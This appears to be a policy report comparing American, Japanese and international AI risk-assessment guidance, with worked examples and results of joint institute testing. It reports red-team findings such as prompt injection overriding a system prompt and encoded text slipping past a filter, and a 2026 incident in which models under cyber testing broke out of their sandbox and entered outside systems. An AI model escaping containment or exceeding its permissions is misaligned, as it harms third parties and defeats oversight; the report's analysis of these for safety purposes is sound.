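Another company could organise an exercise in much the same way by copying the guide's roles, order of steps and example documents. An auditor could ask for the plan, the scenarios, the logs, both reports and the improvement plan, and check whether a later attack tested each repair. This makes the guide clearly more specific than the guide to evaluation perspectives, and specificity is the first test of a proto-standard. The main limit is that the institute lets companies adapt the steps, so an auditor would first have to know which ones the company had chosen.

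Repeating a recorded attack is also fairly straightforward, but finding one depends on the team's skill, as AISI Japan acknowledges for manual red teaming. In the retrieval exercise, 39 of the 100 procedures were changes or additions the team made during the work, and these produced three of the seven successes. Only an added procedure revealed the possible leak of the system prompt, so a team that kept to its prepared list would have missed it.

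Such a team would also have underestimated prompt injection. Only one of the three injection attacks came unchanged from the prepared list, and it had the mildest impact. The testers had to look at the system's answers and think of something better to try to come up with the other two. The modified attack got encoded text past the output filter, and the added one let a user override the system prompt.

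An auditor who confirms that a red team completed all fifteen steps still learns little about how good its attackers were. A company could roughly gauge this by hiring two teams to attack the same system independently and estimating how many weaknesses they missed. If one team finds six weaknesses, the other finds four, and three are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 6 × 4 ÷ 3 = 8. The teams found seven between them, so about one would remain. The true total is probably higher, since both teams are likely to find the easy weaknesses and miss the hard ones.

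## What did the Network's members agree on risk assessment in 2024?

The ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed that a risk assessment of advanced AI should have six qualities, and that each member could apply them in its own way. Their *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) is about two pages long and dates from 20 November 2024, when the members first met in San Francisco. It is much more general than the American and Japanese documents, with no equivalent of the fifteen steps in Japan's red-teaming guide.

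The subject is also broad. The Network doesn't define "advanced AI systems", but its examples are general-purpose AI, frontier AI, dual-use foundation models and the more advanced kinds of generative AI. "Dual-use foundation model" is the term in NIST AI 800-1, "general-purpose AI" comes from EU law, and British officials used "frontier AI" at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Members therefore didn't have to give up their own terms. The list helps readers a little by showing that the terms overlap heavily, but it doesn't give the members a common vocabulary.

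### What an outsider could check

Each of the six aspects mixes things that someone could verify with things that are only aims.

| Aspect | What an outsider could check | What remains an aim or a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Actionable | Whether a range of stakeholders helped to define the priority risks, if the assessor chose any | Mitigations that are "proportionate and effective" |
| Transparent | Whether the assessor published its methods and results | How much to publish |
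| Comprehensive | Whether the assessor used several methods and linked each risk to its possible impact on users | Estimates that are "balanced" |
| Multistakeholder | Whether people from other disciplines and sectors took part | How much influence they had |
| Iterative | Whether there was a schedule, an assessment before release and monitoring afterwards | How often to assess |
| Reproducible | Whether records exist, and whether someone else can repeat the work from them | How closely the results have to match |

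The last two rows are the easiest to check. Suppose the developer from the phishing example tests its model once before release, never looks at it again and deletes its prompts. It has clearly fallen short on monitoring and documentation, and anyone who asked for its files could confirm this. It would be much harder to show that the developer had fallen short on "multistakeholder", because a short meeting with one criminologist might count as consulting another discipline.

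The most demanding word is "falsifiable", which the Network applies to estimates of risk and which means that later evidence could prove them wrong. For example, "this model will raise the success rate of phishing by less than half a percentage point within a year" is falsifiable, while "this model may assist criminals" isn't in practice. An institute that took the word seriously would publish predictions it might later have to admit were wrong.

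However, the Network also wants these estimates to account for how AI could help solve the world's greatest challenges, such as meeting the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Including these benefits in the risk estimate makes it harder to see how large the risk is, and a vague benefit could offset a fairly precise harm. The benefits may well matter when someone decides whether to release a model, but it would be clearer to estimate them separately and then weigh them against the risks.

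Transparency and reproducibility are also harder to achieve when the subject is dangerous. An institute can't publish every detail of a test on biological weapons, so most outsiders can't repeat it. The Network accepts this and says disclosure decisions should account for safety, privacy and commercial considerations. Commercial considerations are the weakest reason to withhold details, because almost any company could claim that its test results are commercially sensitive.

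Another problem is that the Network doesn't say who should carry out an assessment. An institute can run tests and keep records, but usually only the developer can reduce the risk before release or watch how customers use the model. If nobody monitors a model after its release, the institute and the developer could each reasonably think the other was responsible.

### The words that limit the commitment

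The statement by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes uses "should" 18 times and never uses "must", so the six qualities it lists for risk assessments are recommendations. The summary in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, incorrectly uses the word "requires" for them, though a second editor had not yet reviewed that summary.

The members commit most firmly to building on the six aspects to establish a shared scientific basis for risk assessment. They say this "may" involve joint assessments and cooperative research, so a member could decline to take part in either without breaking the agreement.

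The joint statement says assessments should be transparent "to the greatest extent possible" and reproducible "to the extent possible". Some allowance is sensible, since nobody can repeat a test on a model that its developer has withdrawn. But an assessor doesn't have to explain why it couldn't do more. The Network could easily have asked for an explanation, as NIST does in AI 800-1 when a developer replaces a practice.

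The broadest limit on the agreement is in the introduction, where members "retain flexibility to conduct, apply, and adapt any risk assessments" in line with international and domestic frameworks. The same clause covers trade-offs between risks and benefits, so two members could agree on how dangerous a model is and still disagree about whether it should be released.

A clause of this kind was probably unavoidable, because a single procedure for all ten members would have forced some of them to change their laws or policies. *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the EU's binding AI Act with the voluntary approach in the United States and the United Kingdom. Japan also relies mainly on voluntary rules, which work there partly because companies have a strong culture of compliance. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk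 and colleagues, 2025) points out that the institutes' powers also differ, since the EU's AI Office can investigate possible breaches of the law and the British institute can't.

Still, the clause is broader than these legal differences require, because a "domestic framework" could be a voluntary policy that an institute wrote and can change on its own. The members could have allowed exceptions only where the law required them.

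Cautious wording is normal in diplomatic texts and doesn't necessarily show bad faith. The mission statement that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) issued the next day uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" in its plans for each of its four areas: research, testing, guidance and inclusion.

### Thresholds without numbers

A threshold here is a level of risk or capability that calls for a response, such as delaying a release. The Network mentions thresholds once, as an example of the criteria an assessor could use. It says an organisation "can" define its risk tolerance in advance and use example scenarios to show when a risk would reach that level. But it gives no figures or scenarios of its own and doesn't name any dangerous capabilities.

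Six months earlier, 27 countries and the EU, including all ten future members of the Network, had planned to go further. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they planned to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without mitigations. They also described capabilities that might pose such a risk, including meaningfully helping non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight.

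They hoped to develop proposals before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), sixteen companies had also accepted several duties that are optional or absent in the Network's text.

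| Subject | Companies' commitments, May 2024 | Joint statement, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Set them and explain how | One possible kind of criterion |
| Examples | Give specific situations in which the risk would be intolerable | Example scenarios "can" be useful |
| Risk above the limit | Don't develop or deploy the model if mitigations can't bring the risk down | Nothing specific |
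| Sensitive information | Share details unsuitable for the public with trusted actors, such as home governments, as appropriate | Account for safety, privacy and commercial considerations |

The companies' commitments are voluntary too, and each company chooses its own thresholds. The comparison is slightly unfair in the last two rows, because the Network described how to assess a risk and the companies described how to run their businesses. But an assessor needs something to compare a risk with, and a company that had already promised to set thresholds could follow the whole joint statement without setting any.

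There was a reasonable case for leaving out numbers. Two defensible methods can put the same model on opposite sides of a limit, as the phishing calculation showed, and in 2024 the institutes had barely started to compare their methods. That doesn't explain why they also left out the capabilities their own ministers had described in May, which they could have named without measuring anything.

### Who drafted it, and what it builds on

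The EU's AI Office coordinated the joint statement with the UK, according to the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024). By March 2025 the British institute had evaluated 16 models, while the AI Office had not yet done a technical evaluation, as Thurnherr and colleagues note. The AI Office was, however, drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI with more than 1,000 stakeholders. The joint statement contains neither test methods nor legal duties, so it draws little on either body's strengths.

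The members list several earlier agreements as the basis for their joint statement. They first name the Bletchley Declaration, which the EU and 28 countries, including China, signed in November 2023. The signatories encouraged developers to be transparent and called for evaluation metrics and tools for safety testing, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *28 countries and the EU sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI*. The members also cite the OECD's work, the commitments companies made in Seoul, and the Hiroshima Process, in which the G7 countries adopted principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI.

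The joint statement's closest predecessor is probably the UK Government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the Network's founding document. Its signatories acknowledged the need for an "interdisciplinary, and reproducible body of evidence", so at least two of the six qualities had a clear precedent. They also intended to promote international standards, which the joint statement doesn't mention.

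The ministers' plan for thresholds isn't on the list either, although the phrase "other relevant initiatives" may cover it. The omission could be accidental, but a reader who looked up every agreement the statement names would miss the one in which governments had planned to set limits themselves.

### The follow-up promised for Paris

Most of the promised follow-up was discussion. NIST announced that in San Francisco the Network planned to ask members and outside experts how to "operationalize" a shared approach, and to build a roadmap for aligning their work. Risk assessment was one of the meeting's three tracks, alongside model testing and the risks of synthetic content. The European Commission expected the risk-assessment track to consider how the work could advance before the Paris summit. Nobody publicly promised a finished procedure by then, but a roadmap could have settled some basic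 questions, such as how often to reassess a model and what records to keep.

The Network met again in Paris, according to *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*, from Australia's industry department (DISR). But no roadmap or second text on risk assessment from that meeting has been found. The published work was about testing. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) mentions a joint test in Paris, following the one announced in San Francisco. *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (2025), from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), lists a joint testing report with Japan.

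Other evidence also suggests that governments published no usable proposals before Paris. In slides about the Network, Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, describes all three tracks but reports later results only for joint testing. In March 2025, Thurnherr and colleagues were still proposing that the British institute and the AI Office jointly research how to set risk thresholds, which they would hardly have needed to do if such proposals existed. The members may have continued the work in private, but assessors elsewhere can't use unpublished work.

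Politics probably contributed to the track going quiet. The American administration changed in January 2025, and the Network had no settled chair between the Paris summit and July, according to Korea AISI. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) reports that the United States and the United Kingdom also refused to sign the summit's general statement on AI. None of this proves the cause. Joint tests continued through the same months, so the members could still cooperate when they had a specific task. Agreeing on acceptable risk is harder than running a test together, and may have been the easiest thing to drop.

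### A shared minimum, or an agreement that changed nothing?

On a generous reading, ten governments with very different laws found a minimum they could all accept. An assessment done once, by engineers alone, with no records and no monitoring after release, would fall short of that minimum on several counts. In 2024 it was useful to have this in writing from both the EU, which regulates AI by law, and the United States, which relied mostly on voluntary measures. A civil servant who had to justify spending on repeat assessments could cite the statement.

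The less generous reading is that every member could sign because none had to change anything. A government is unlikely to object to assessments that are useful, transparent and repeatable. The members did not agree on how much risk is too much, where they were most likely to differ, and the flexibility clause let each of them keep its existing practices.

The US institute, which chaired the Network, published the second draft of AI 800-1 eight weeks after the joint statement. This draft dropped the first draft's firmer advice on written risk limits and independent red teams. Neither change conflicted with the joint statement, which makes setting a risk tolerance in advance optional and mentions independent evaluators only as people who might repeat the work. The second draft also gives fuller advice on making tests reproducible, which fits the joint statement well.

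The generous reading therefore seems right about records and repetition, where the members shared an aim and had little reason to disagree. The less generous reading is more convincing on the level of acceptable risk, because the Network's chair could loosen its own advice without breaking any agreement it had made.

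## Where do the documents agree, and where do they part?

AI 800-1, Japan's two guides and the joint statement largely agree on when to assess an AI system, and all of them let each organisation choose how much risk to accept. They differ on which harms to look for and where to start looking. Two careful companies could therefore follow different texts and produce assessments with little in common.

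### Nine subjects compared

The table below uses the latest version of each text: the January 2025 draft of AI 800-1, version 1.20 of Japan's evaluation guide, version 1.10 of its red-teaming guide, and the joint statement as published. The marks in the last column compare, in order, AI 800-1 with Japan's guides, AI 800-1 with the joint statement, and Japan's guides with the joint statement.

"Same" means both texts give the same instruction or cover the same topics. "Other method" means they have the same aim but recommend different methods. "Silent" means one text leaves out an important part of the subject. Each cell starts with the passage on which the mark is based.

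| Subject | AI 800-1 | Japan's guides | Joint statement | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Practice 4.1: the model during training, after training and inside a product | Evaluation guide, on timing: the data, the model and the whole system | "Comprehensive": the risk from a system deployed to users | Same; other method; other method |
| Harms | Scope: deliberate misuse only | Evaluation guide, on scope: direct effects on end users and outside systems | Opening paragraph: use and misuse, "accidentally or intentionally" | Silent; silent; other method |
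| Main reader | Scope: the model's first developer | Both guides, on readers: managers and executives at developers and providers | No passage | Same, for developers; silent; silent |
| Starting point | Practice 1.2: threat profiles | Evaluation guide: a list of twelve perspectives; red-teaming guide, step 6: risk scenarios | "Actionable": priority risks, if the assessor chooses any | Other method; other method; other method |
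| Red teaming | Practice 4.2: a strong attack on the safeguards | Red-teaming guide: fifteen steps, from proposal to repair | No passage | Other method; silent; silent |
| Thresholds | Practices 2.1 and 5.3: the organisation's own tolerance | Evaluation guide, on management: a tolerance set by senior management | "Actionable": a tolerance the organisation can define in advance | Same; same; same |
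| Outside evaluators | Section 3: a complement to the developer's own work | Evaluation guide, on evaluators: a complement to the company's own work | "Reproducible": people who can repeat the assessment | Same; other method; other method |
| Disclosure | Practice 7.1: public reports on methods and results | Evaluation guide, on transparency: reasonable information for stakeholders | "Transparent": methods and results, as far as possible | Other method; same; other method |
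| Monitoring | Practice 6.1: watch for misuse | Evaluation guide, on timing and agents: test again during use, and observe agents at work | "Iterative": regular assessments, and monitoring after release | Other method; same; same |

In total, there are 9 marks of "same", 12 of "other method" and 6 of "silent". The marks are judgements, and a stricter reader could change several from "same" to "other method".

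The only subject with three marks of "same" is thresholds, where the texts agree to leave the level of acceptable risk to someone else.

The monitoring row shows a different problem. The joint statement from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is so general that two texts can each match it without matching each other. A developer that scans its customers' accounts for fraud is doing what the statement recommends, and so is a company that re-tests its chatbot every three months, though these are different activities. The American and Japanese institutes both agreed to the statement, but this is weak evidence that their own guidance has converged.

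The difference in starting point probably has the largest practical effect. A threat profile starts with someone who wants to cause harm and moves on to how they might use the model, while a list of perspectives starts with the qualities the system should have and moves on to what could go wrong.

Each approach can miss some risks. A team that writes only threat profiles will miss harms that no attacker wants, such as a chatbot that misstates a fee. A team that works through a list can miss an attack that combines several small failures. For example, a fraudster might get a little personal information from a system, use it to write a convincing message, and then use the message to manipulate a customer. The system could pass separate checks for privacy, toxic output and manipulation and still be useful to the fraudster. The risk scenarios in Japan's red-teaming guide would help catch such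 an attack, but only if someone in the brainstorming session thinks of the combination.

Japan's institute hopes that outside evaluation of AI will grow into something like accounting audits. The U.S. AI Safety Institute similarly suggests that third parties can help define standards for managing misuse risk and formalise audits. Both leave questions open, such as how much evidence is enough, and rely on a profession that barely exists yet to settle them.

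### Safety, risk and red teaming

The three central terms have different definitions, where they have any.

| Term | AI 800-1 | Japan's guides | Joint statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | No separate definition; "public safety" is shorthand for security, economic security, and public health or safety | "AI safety" is a state that combines safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency; "safety" alone means avoiding harm to life, body, property, mind and the environment | No definition |
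| Risk | The probability of a harm combined with its size | No general definition; risks to society include physical, psychological and economic ones | No definition; severity and likelihood are possible grounds for giving a risk priority |
| Red teaming | A structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system | A way to check an organisation's responses and countermeasures from an attacker's point of view | Term not used |

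AI 800-1 defines safety in terms of harm to the public, while the Japanese guides define it mainly in terms of harm to the system's users. Japan includes privacy in AI safety, but the U.S. AI Safety Institute mainly treats users' privacy as something to preserve when monitoring for misuse.

The documents also use "foundation model" in different senses, which a reader could easily miss without checking the glossaries. The Japan AI Safety Institute borrowed Stanford University's broad definition of a model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The American institute uses the term as shorthand for a dual-use foundation model, which has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and could perform well at dangerous tasks. A small model used for translation could therefore meet the Japanese definition but not the American one.

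The definitions of red teaming differ more subtly. The AI 800-1 glossary lists "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors" among a red team's possible findings, so a team could look for a system that misbehaves without an attacker. But Practice 4.2 narrows the job to checking whether threat actors can get past the safeguards. AISI Japan's definition specifies an attacker and also covers the organisation's response to an attack. A red team following the American guidance could therefore give a system a good report without testing how the company would respond to one.

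These differences don't stop people from working together, because they can always explain what they mean. But short statements such as "the model passed a safety evaluation" or "an independent team red-teamed the system" can mislead when they are repeated without their definitions. A buyer in another country should ask which harms the evaluators looked for before relying on either statement.

### Common ancestors

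Some of the agreement comes from shared sources. The most important American source is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary 2023 guide to managing AI risks of all kinds. AI 800-1 takes its definition of risk from the framework and recommends using the two together. The official summary of the Japan AI Safety Institute's evaluation guide lists the framework among the guide's foreign sources, along with NIST's companion profile on generative AI, two texts from Singapore and an international scientific report prepared for the Seoul summit.

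The two institutes took different things from the framework, though. The American institute took the idea of risk as the probability of harm combined with its size, and applied it to one kind of harm. Five of the qualities of trustworthy AI listed in the framework (safety, security, privacy, fairness and transparency) are among the six key elements in Japan's guide, but the guide doesn't define risk. This helps explain why the texts can sound related and still lead to different work.

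Japan's AI Guidelines for Business influenced Japan's guides more directly. Version 1.10 of the Japan AI Safety Institute's evaluation guide defines 15 terms, 11 of which come from those guidelines. The two ministries that maintain the guidelines published version 1.2 on 31 March 2026, according to AI Blockchain IoT Newsletter's *The “AI Guidelines for Business (Ver1.2)” for fiscal year 2025 were published* (2026). The institute revised its evaluation guide about three months later.

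The G7's Hiroshima Process is the only one of these predecessors named in all four texts. Both Japanese guides mention it as background and as an example of Japan's leadership. The joint statement lists it among earlier progress. AI 800-1 mentions it only in a recommendation that companies consider aligning their public reports with existing commitments, including the G7 code of conduct. That recommendation is the most useful of the three references because it could save a company from writing two reports, but it is weak evidence of a common method.

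### What the crosswalks prove

The first of the two US–Japan crosswalks, in April 2024, compared the terms in NIST's risk framework and Japan's AI Guidelines for Business. The second, in September, compared their contents.

A crosswalk shows that people read both texts closely and found passages on the same subjects. A Japanese company with an American customer can use the crosswalk's tables to find the passage the customer is asking about, and officials who have argued over the meaning of "transparency" are less likely to misunderstand each other later.

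A match in a table comparing two documents doesn't prove that the matched passages require the same work. Japan's evaluation guide has such a table, which the Japan AI Safety Institute calls a high-level mapping. A dot means that a foreign text contains something related to one of Japan's evaluation perspectives. One sentence on privacy could get the same dot as a chapter with tests and pass marks, so a company that has done everything under one heading can't conclude from the dot that it has done anything under the other.

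The US–Japan crosswalks also compare the parent frameworks of the documents discussed here, not the documents themselves. The first crosswalk came out before AI 800-1 existed even as a draft. Japan's own mapping to foreign texts doesn't cover AI 800-1 either, and it leaves out the two perspectives for AI agents that Japan's institute added in 2026.

Crosswalks also go out of date. The ministries have revised the Japanese guidelines since 2024, so a table that matched the old text may point to a passage that has changed. The institute warns that its own mapping is current as of its publication date and may change.

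A crosswalk would be more useful if it listed records instead of subjects. For each pair of passages, it would show a record that satisfies both, or show that none does.

### A bank builds an assistant

Suppose a developer releases a general-purpose model through an online service, and a bank rents it to build an assistant that answers customers' questions, looks up their accounts and blocks lost cards. All figures in this example are invented.

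| Document | Developer | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 | Work through all seven objectives, and tell companies that build on the model what they should do to manage misuse | Start from the developer's information, and review the practices as necessary, especially those on safeguards and monitoring |
| Japan's evaluation guide | Check the training data and then the model's output | Check the whole assistant, including the documents it searches and the services it connects to |
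| Japan's red-teaming guide | Attack its own system before release and after important changes | Attack the assistant in the same way, with less information about the rented model |
| Joint statement | No task assigned by name | No task assigned by name |

Under the joint statement, either firm could leave the whole assessment to the other, including the job of involving people who may be directly affected, such as the bank's customers.

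Some records would serve twice:

- The developer's account of its red teaming. Under Practice 4.2, it covers the team's goal, expertise, time and level of access. The bank needs much the same facts to decide which attacks its own team should repeat under the Japanese guide.
- The developer's description of its capability tests. Under Practice 4.1, it should be detailed enough for someone to reproduce the test, which also fits the Network's recommendation on reproducibility.
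- Information about training data. The developer can use it in its public report, and the bank can use it for Japan's data quality perspective, which it couldn't check alone.
- The bank's logs. Japan's verifiability perspective calls for them, and they are also the raw material for monitoring misuse under AI 800-1.

A threat profile and a risk scenario can share some text, but neither can replace the other without changes. The profile identifies an attacker and their goal, while the scenario identifies the part of the system that could fail. The bank would have to add details of its own databases and filters to the developer's profile before its red team could use it.

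Other records wouldn't transfer. When assessing misuse, the developer has little use for the bank's scores for readability and grammar. The bank can't do much with an estimate of how much the model helps people make weapons, except perhaps decide whether to rent the model.

The documents also complement each other in ways that neither institute seems to have planned. The bank's red team needs the developer's permission to attack the model, because the terms of service may forbid it. If the developer had a safe harbour policy that also waived its terms for red teams, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests, the bank's exercise could be much easier. The bank should also repeat its exercise when the model changes, and it would know when to do so if the developer updated its public report with each major version. The bank would still miss small updates, which can break a filter just as easily.

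The guidance on monitoring is harder to reconcile. The American institute suggests that developers ask distributors of their models to watch for misuse and share information about their monitoring. The bank's logs contain its customers' financial details, which it has to protect under Japan's privacy perspective and probably under banking law. The bank could send the developer only counts of suspicious requests, which might show that an attack is spreading but wouldn't show how it works.

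If both firms followed only AI 800-1, they might not check whether the assistant gives wrong answers about fees, treats customers unequally or accidentally reveals one customer's balance to another. These are the failures the bank's customers are most likely to meet.

If both followed only the Japanese guides, they would probably catch many of those failures. But the developer would have no instruction to forecast dangerous capabilities before training, estimate how much the model adds to what criminals can already do, or publish regular reports on misuse. The developer could test whether the finished model refuses to help with a weapon, but not measure how much help the model could give if the refusal failed.

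With only the joint statement, they would have six sensible aims and no test.

All three routes would leave out a comparison that matters a lot to the bank. Suppose its call centre answers 2% of questions wrongly and the assistant answers 1.5% wrongly. Replacing the call centre would reduce mistakes by a quarter, but the assistant would fail a strict yes-or-no reading of Japan's test items because it sometimes misleads customers. The idea of marginal risk in AI 800-1 would suit this comparison well, but AI 800-1 applies it only to deliberate misuse. The bank would have to extend the idea to the harms covered by Japan's test items.

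### Are they just complements?

One could argue that these differences are harmless because the documents are meant for different readers. AI 800-1 is for companies that build models, while the Japanese guides are for companies that build systems with those models. A complete assessment would need both kinds of guidance.

The bank case partly supports this. Each text covers harms that the other leaves out, and several records are useful when one firm passes them to the other.

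Both Japanese guides name AI developers among their main readers, and the evaluation guide covers training data and the model as well as the finished system. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advises companies further down the supply chain to review all the practices in NIST AI 800-1 if necessary. The texts therefore don't support the proposed division of labour. A company that trains a model and sells a chatbot based on it is among the main readers of every guide, so it has to decide what to do where they overlap.

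Priorities are one such place. Suppose the company finds two ways to attack a chatbot it has built for a bank. The first lets a fraudster learn a single customer's balance, which would happen about 1,000 times a year and cost $50 each time. The second lets a fraudster copy much of the customer database, which has a 2% chance of happening in a given year and would cost $20 million.

Using the example method in Japan's red-teaming guide, the company could give the first attack 3 points for feasibility and 1 for impact, and the second 1 for feasibility and 3 for impact. Both score 4, so both are medium risks and their repairs can wait until the company replaces the system. If it multiplies likelihood by impact, as the American institute suggests for rare and damaging events, it gets:

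first attack: 1,000 × $50 = $50,000 a year

second attack: 0.02 × $20,000,000 = $400,000 a year

The second risk is eight times as large. Adding points would work if each extra point multiplied likelihood or harm by the same amount and the scale were long enough, because adding exponents is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. But here the cost differs by a factor of 400,000 and the frequency by a factor of 50,000, and three points can't cover such wide ranges. The company could use its own scoring method under either text, so the two don't impose contradictory rules, but following both faithfully can produce two different lists of urgent repairs.

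If AI 800-1 and the Japanese guides were true complements, each would also refer readers to the other where its own coverage ends. The practices in AI 800-1 refer readers to other NIST publications and a few international commitments, but not to the Japanese guides. Japan's institute still reads American work, since it adapted its 2026 definition of an agent system from a NIST notice, but it hasn't told its readers when to turn to AI 800-1.

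The complement argument therefore fairly describes how a developer and a bank could use the texts if they were willing to sort out the overlaps themselves. It is less convincing as a claim that the institutes have divided up the subject. It would also fail if there were an important harm that none of the documents handled properly.

### When nobody intends the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI models had entered real organisations' systems without permission while the companies were testing the models' cyber capabilities. A Japanese law firm describes both cases in its newsletter *AI エージェントは、なぜ実在企業へ侵入したのか* ("Why did AI agents break into real companies?", 2026).

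In the OpenAI case, several models under test found previously unknown vulnerabilities, broke out of their isolated environment and got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The law firm says the models took a task people had given them too far, in an unexpected and unacceptable way, and rejects the idea that they were rebelling against people. The contributing factors were high capability, broad permissions, outside connections, long periods of independent work and weak monitoring.

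This case fits AI 800-1 badly because no criminal was using the model and the U.S. AI Safety Institute excludes accidental harm from the document's scope. Oddly, the document's definition of a dual-use foundation model includes models that could help to evade human control through deception or obfuscation, so such a model is within scope even though an accident it causes is not.

NIST AI 800-1 does contain some advice relevant to containing a model during tests. Objective 4 includes avoiding harm when measuring dangerous activities, and the cyber appendix describes tests in isolated, simulated or otherwise harmless settings. But no practice covers how to check that the isolation works, what to monitor during a test or when to stop it. Objective 3 addresses unauthorized access to the model rather than containment.

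The advice on capability elicitation makes this omission more serious, because an evaluator who follows it well will have a more capable agent inside the test environment. The institute hasn't published the separate guidance on misalignment that MIRI and the Center for AI Policy requested.

Japan's red-teaming guide covers people attacking an AI system, whereas in this case AI systems were doing the attacking. Some of its steps would still transfer quite well. Before an exercise, the team agrees on when to stop, whom to call and how to avoid damaging live systems. A company that tests cyber agents needs the same agreements, but an agent won't necessarily obey a written stopping rule.

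The joint statement from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes is broad enough to cover the incident, but the relevant points would not have shown an engineer what to do differently. It mentions accidental misuse, assessment throughout development and interactions between deployed systems. It also says assessments should involve people who may be directly affected, though Hugging Face could hardly have known that it was in that group.

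Version 1.20 of Japan's evaluation guide is much closer. Its scope includes direct effects on networks, databases and outside services. According to the official summary by the Japan AI Safety Institute, evaluators should check that an agent:

- has access only to the information and tools it needs;
- can't carry out high-risk tasks, such as raising its own permissions, without someone observing and controlling them;
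- doesn't send harmful requests to outside systems.

The institute also wants companies to control how several agents interact. These checks closely match the causes the law firm identified, even though the guide came out days before the attack on Hugging Face.

The check on high-risk tasks covers only those the company has defined in advance, so it may miss what an agent does after finding an unknown vulnerability. A general ban on unapproved outside connections would help, provided the agent can't alter whatever enforces it.

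The guide's other weakness is that it treats the test environment as a safe place for a company to find out whether an agent is dangerous. In this incident, the harm began during testing. A developer could put off the agent checks until it had a product to evaluate, which would be too late to prevent such harm.

Testing alone is also unlikely to reveal such behaviour in time. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation records and found three incidents across six test runs, according to the law firm's newsletter. That is about one run in 23,500. If every run carried the same risk, a company that did 300 runs would have a 1.3% chance of seeing even one case. The real risk surely varied a lot between runs, since an agent with no route to the internet can't break into systems on it. Still, a clean result from a few hundred runs would have been poor evidence that the agents were under control, which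 makes monitoring and a reliable way to stop them more important.

AI 800-1 would need a change of scope or a companion document to cover this kind of harm. Japan's guide could cover most of it with one more test item, in which evaluators would check, before anything else, whether the agent can get out of the company's test environment.

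## Do the institutes get the same results when they test together?

The institutes can get nearly the same score from the same model, but in the clearest published case they did so only after comparing code and correcting a fault in one of the tests. The Network has reported on three joint exercises, which are the best evidence on whether its members get the same results. These exercises are much weaker evidence about the written guides, because the testers worked from shared questions and software and didn't describe their work as applying AI 800-1 or the Japanese guides.

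| | Pilot exercise | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First results | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
| Members involved | US, UK and Singapore, with input from others | All ten | Nine, without the US |
| Who ran the tests | US, UK and Singapore | Singapore and the UK, with repeats by Japan and Australia | Singapore, the UK, the EU and Australia, with variations by France and South Korea |
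| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed agents for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking |
| Subject | School maths, reading, and knowledge in 14 languages | Harmful requests in ten languages; hacking tasks | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages; hacking tasks |
| Grading | Comparison with known answers | For harmful requests, an AI grader and people | For fraud and leaks, two AI graders and people; for hacking, a known answer |

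The members designed the exercises to improve their methods, not to judge the models. In *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), its summary of the multilingual exercise, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system was unsafe or ready for release.

### One model, three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, all three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but the American score was 96.4% and the Singaporean score was 89.9%.

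The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to the limit on answer length and the way the software picked the final number out of the text. In an invented example, a problem asks how many rolls a baker needs to fill 12 trays with 8 rolls each. The model works through the steps and ends with "the answer is 96". If the length limit cuts the text off after "12 × 8 =", the software finds no answer, or takes the 8, and marks the model wrong even though its arithmetic is just as good.

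Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. The share of wrong answers fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, so more than 60% of the mistakes it first counted came from the test, not the model. The British score was 94.8%, still 1.6 points below the American one. Each score has a margin of about half a point, so the gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. The British team used different worked examples, which may explain the gap.

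The teams also used SQuAD2.0, which tests whether a model can answer questions about a passage and recognise when the passage doesn't contain the answer. The model scored 73.3 in the British test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the American one. No team had made a mistake this time, but they had prompted the model differently. The British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions, and the Singaporean team added four examples. The American team wrote more detailed instructions, had the model reason before answering, and spent extra time improving the prompt.

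SQuAD2.0 scores use a measure called F1. It combines precision (*P*), the share of the words in the model's answer that belong to the correct answer, with recall (*R*), the share of the correct answer's words that the model gave:

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

If the correct answer is "Rhine" and the model writes "river Rhine", *P* is 0.5 and *R* is 1, so F1 is 0.67 even though the model is right. A prompt that tells the model to use as few words as possible would raise F1 to 1 without making the model better at reading. It is unclear how much of the American lead came from effects like this.

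The teams can't resolve this difference by comparing code, because they were in effect asking different questions. A tester who wants to know what a determined user could get out of a model would prefer the American approach, which is close to what AI 800-1 recommends for dangerous capabilities, while one interested in what ordinary users will see might prefer plain instructions. If a government set a limit of 80, the same model would score above it in the American test and below it in the other two.

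The teams suggested reporting the range of scores that different prompts produce. A range is more informative than a single number, but someone still has to decide which end of it matters.

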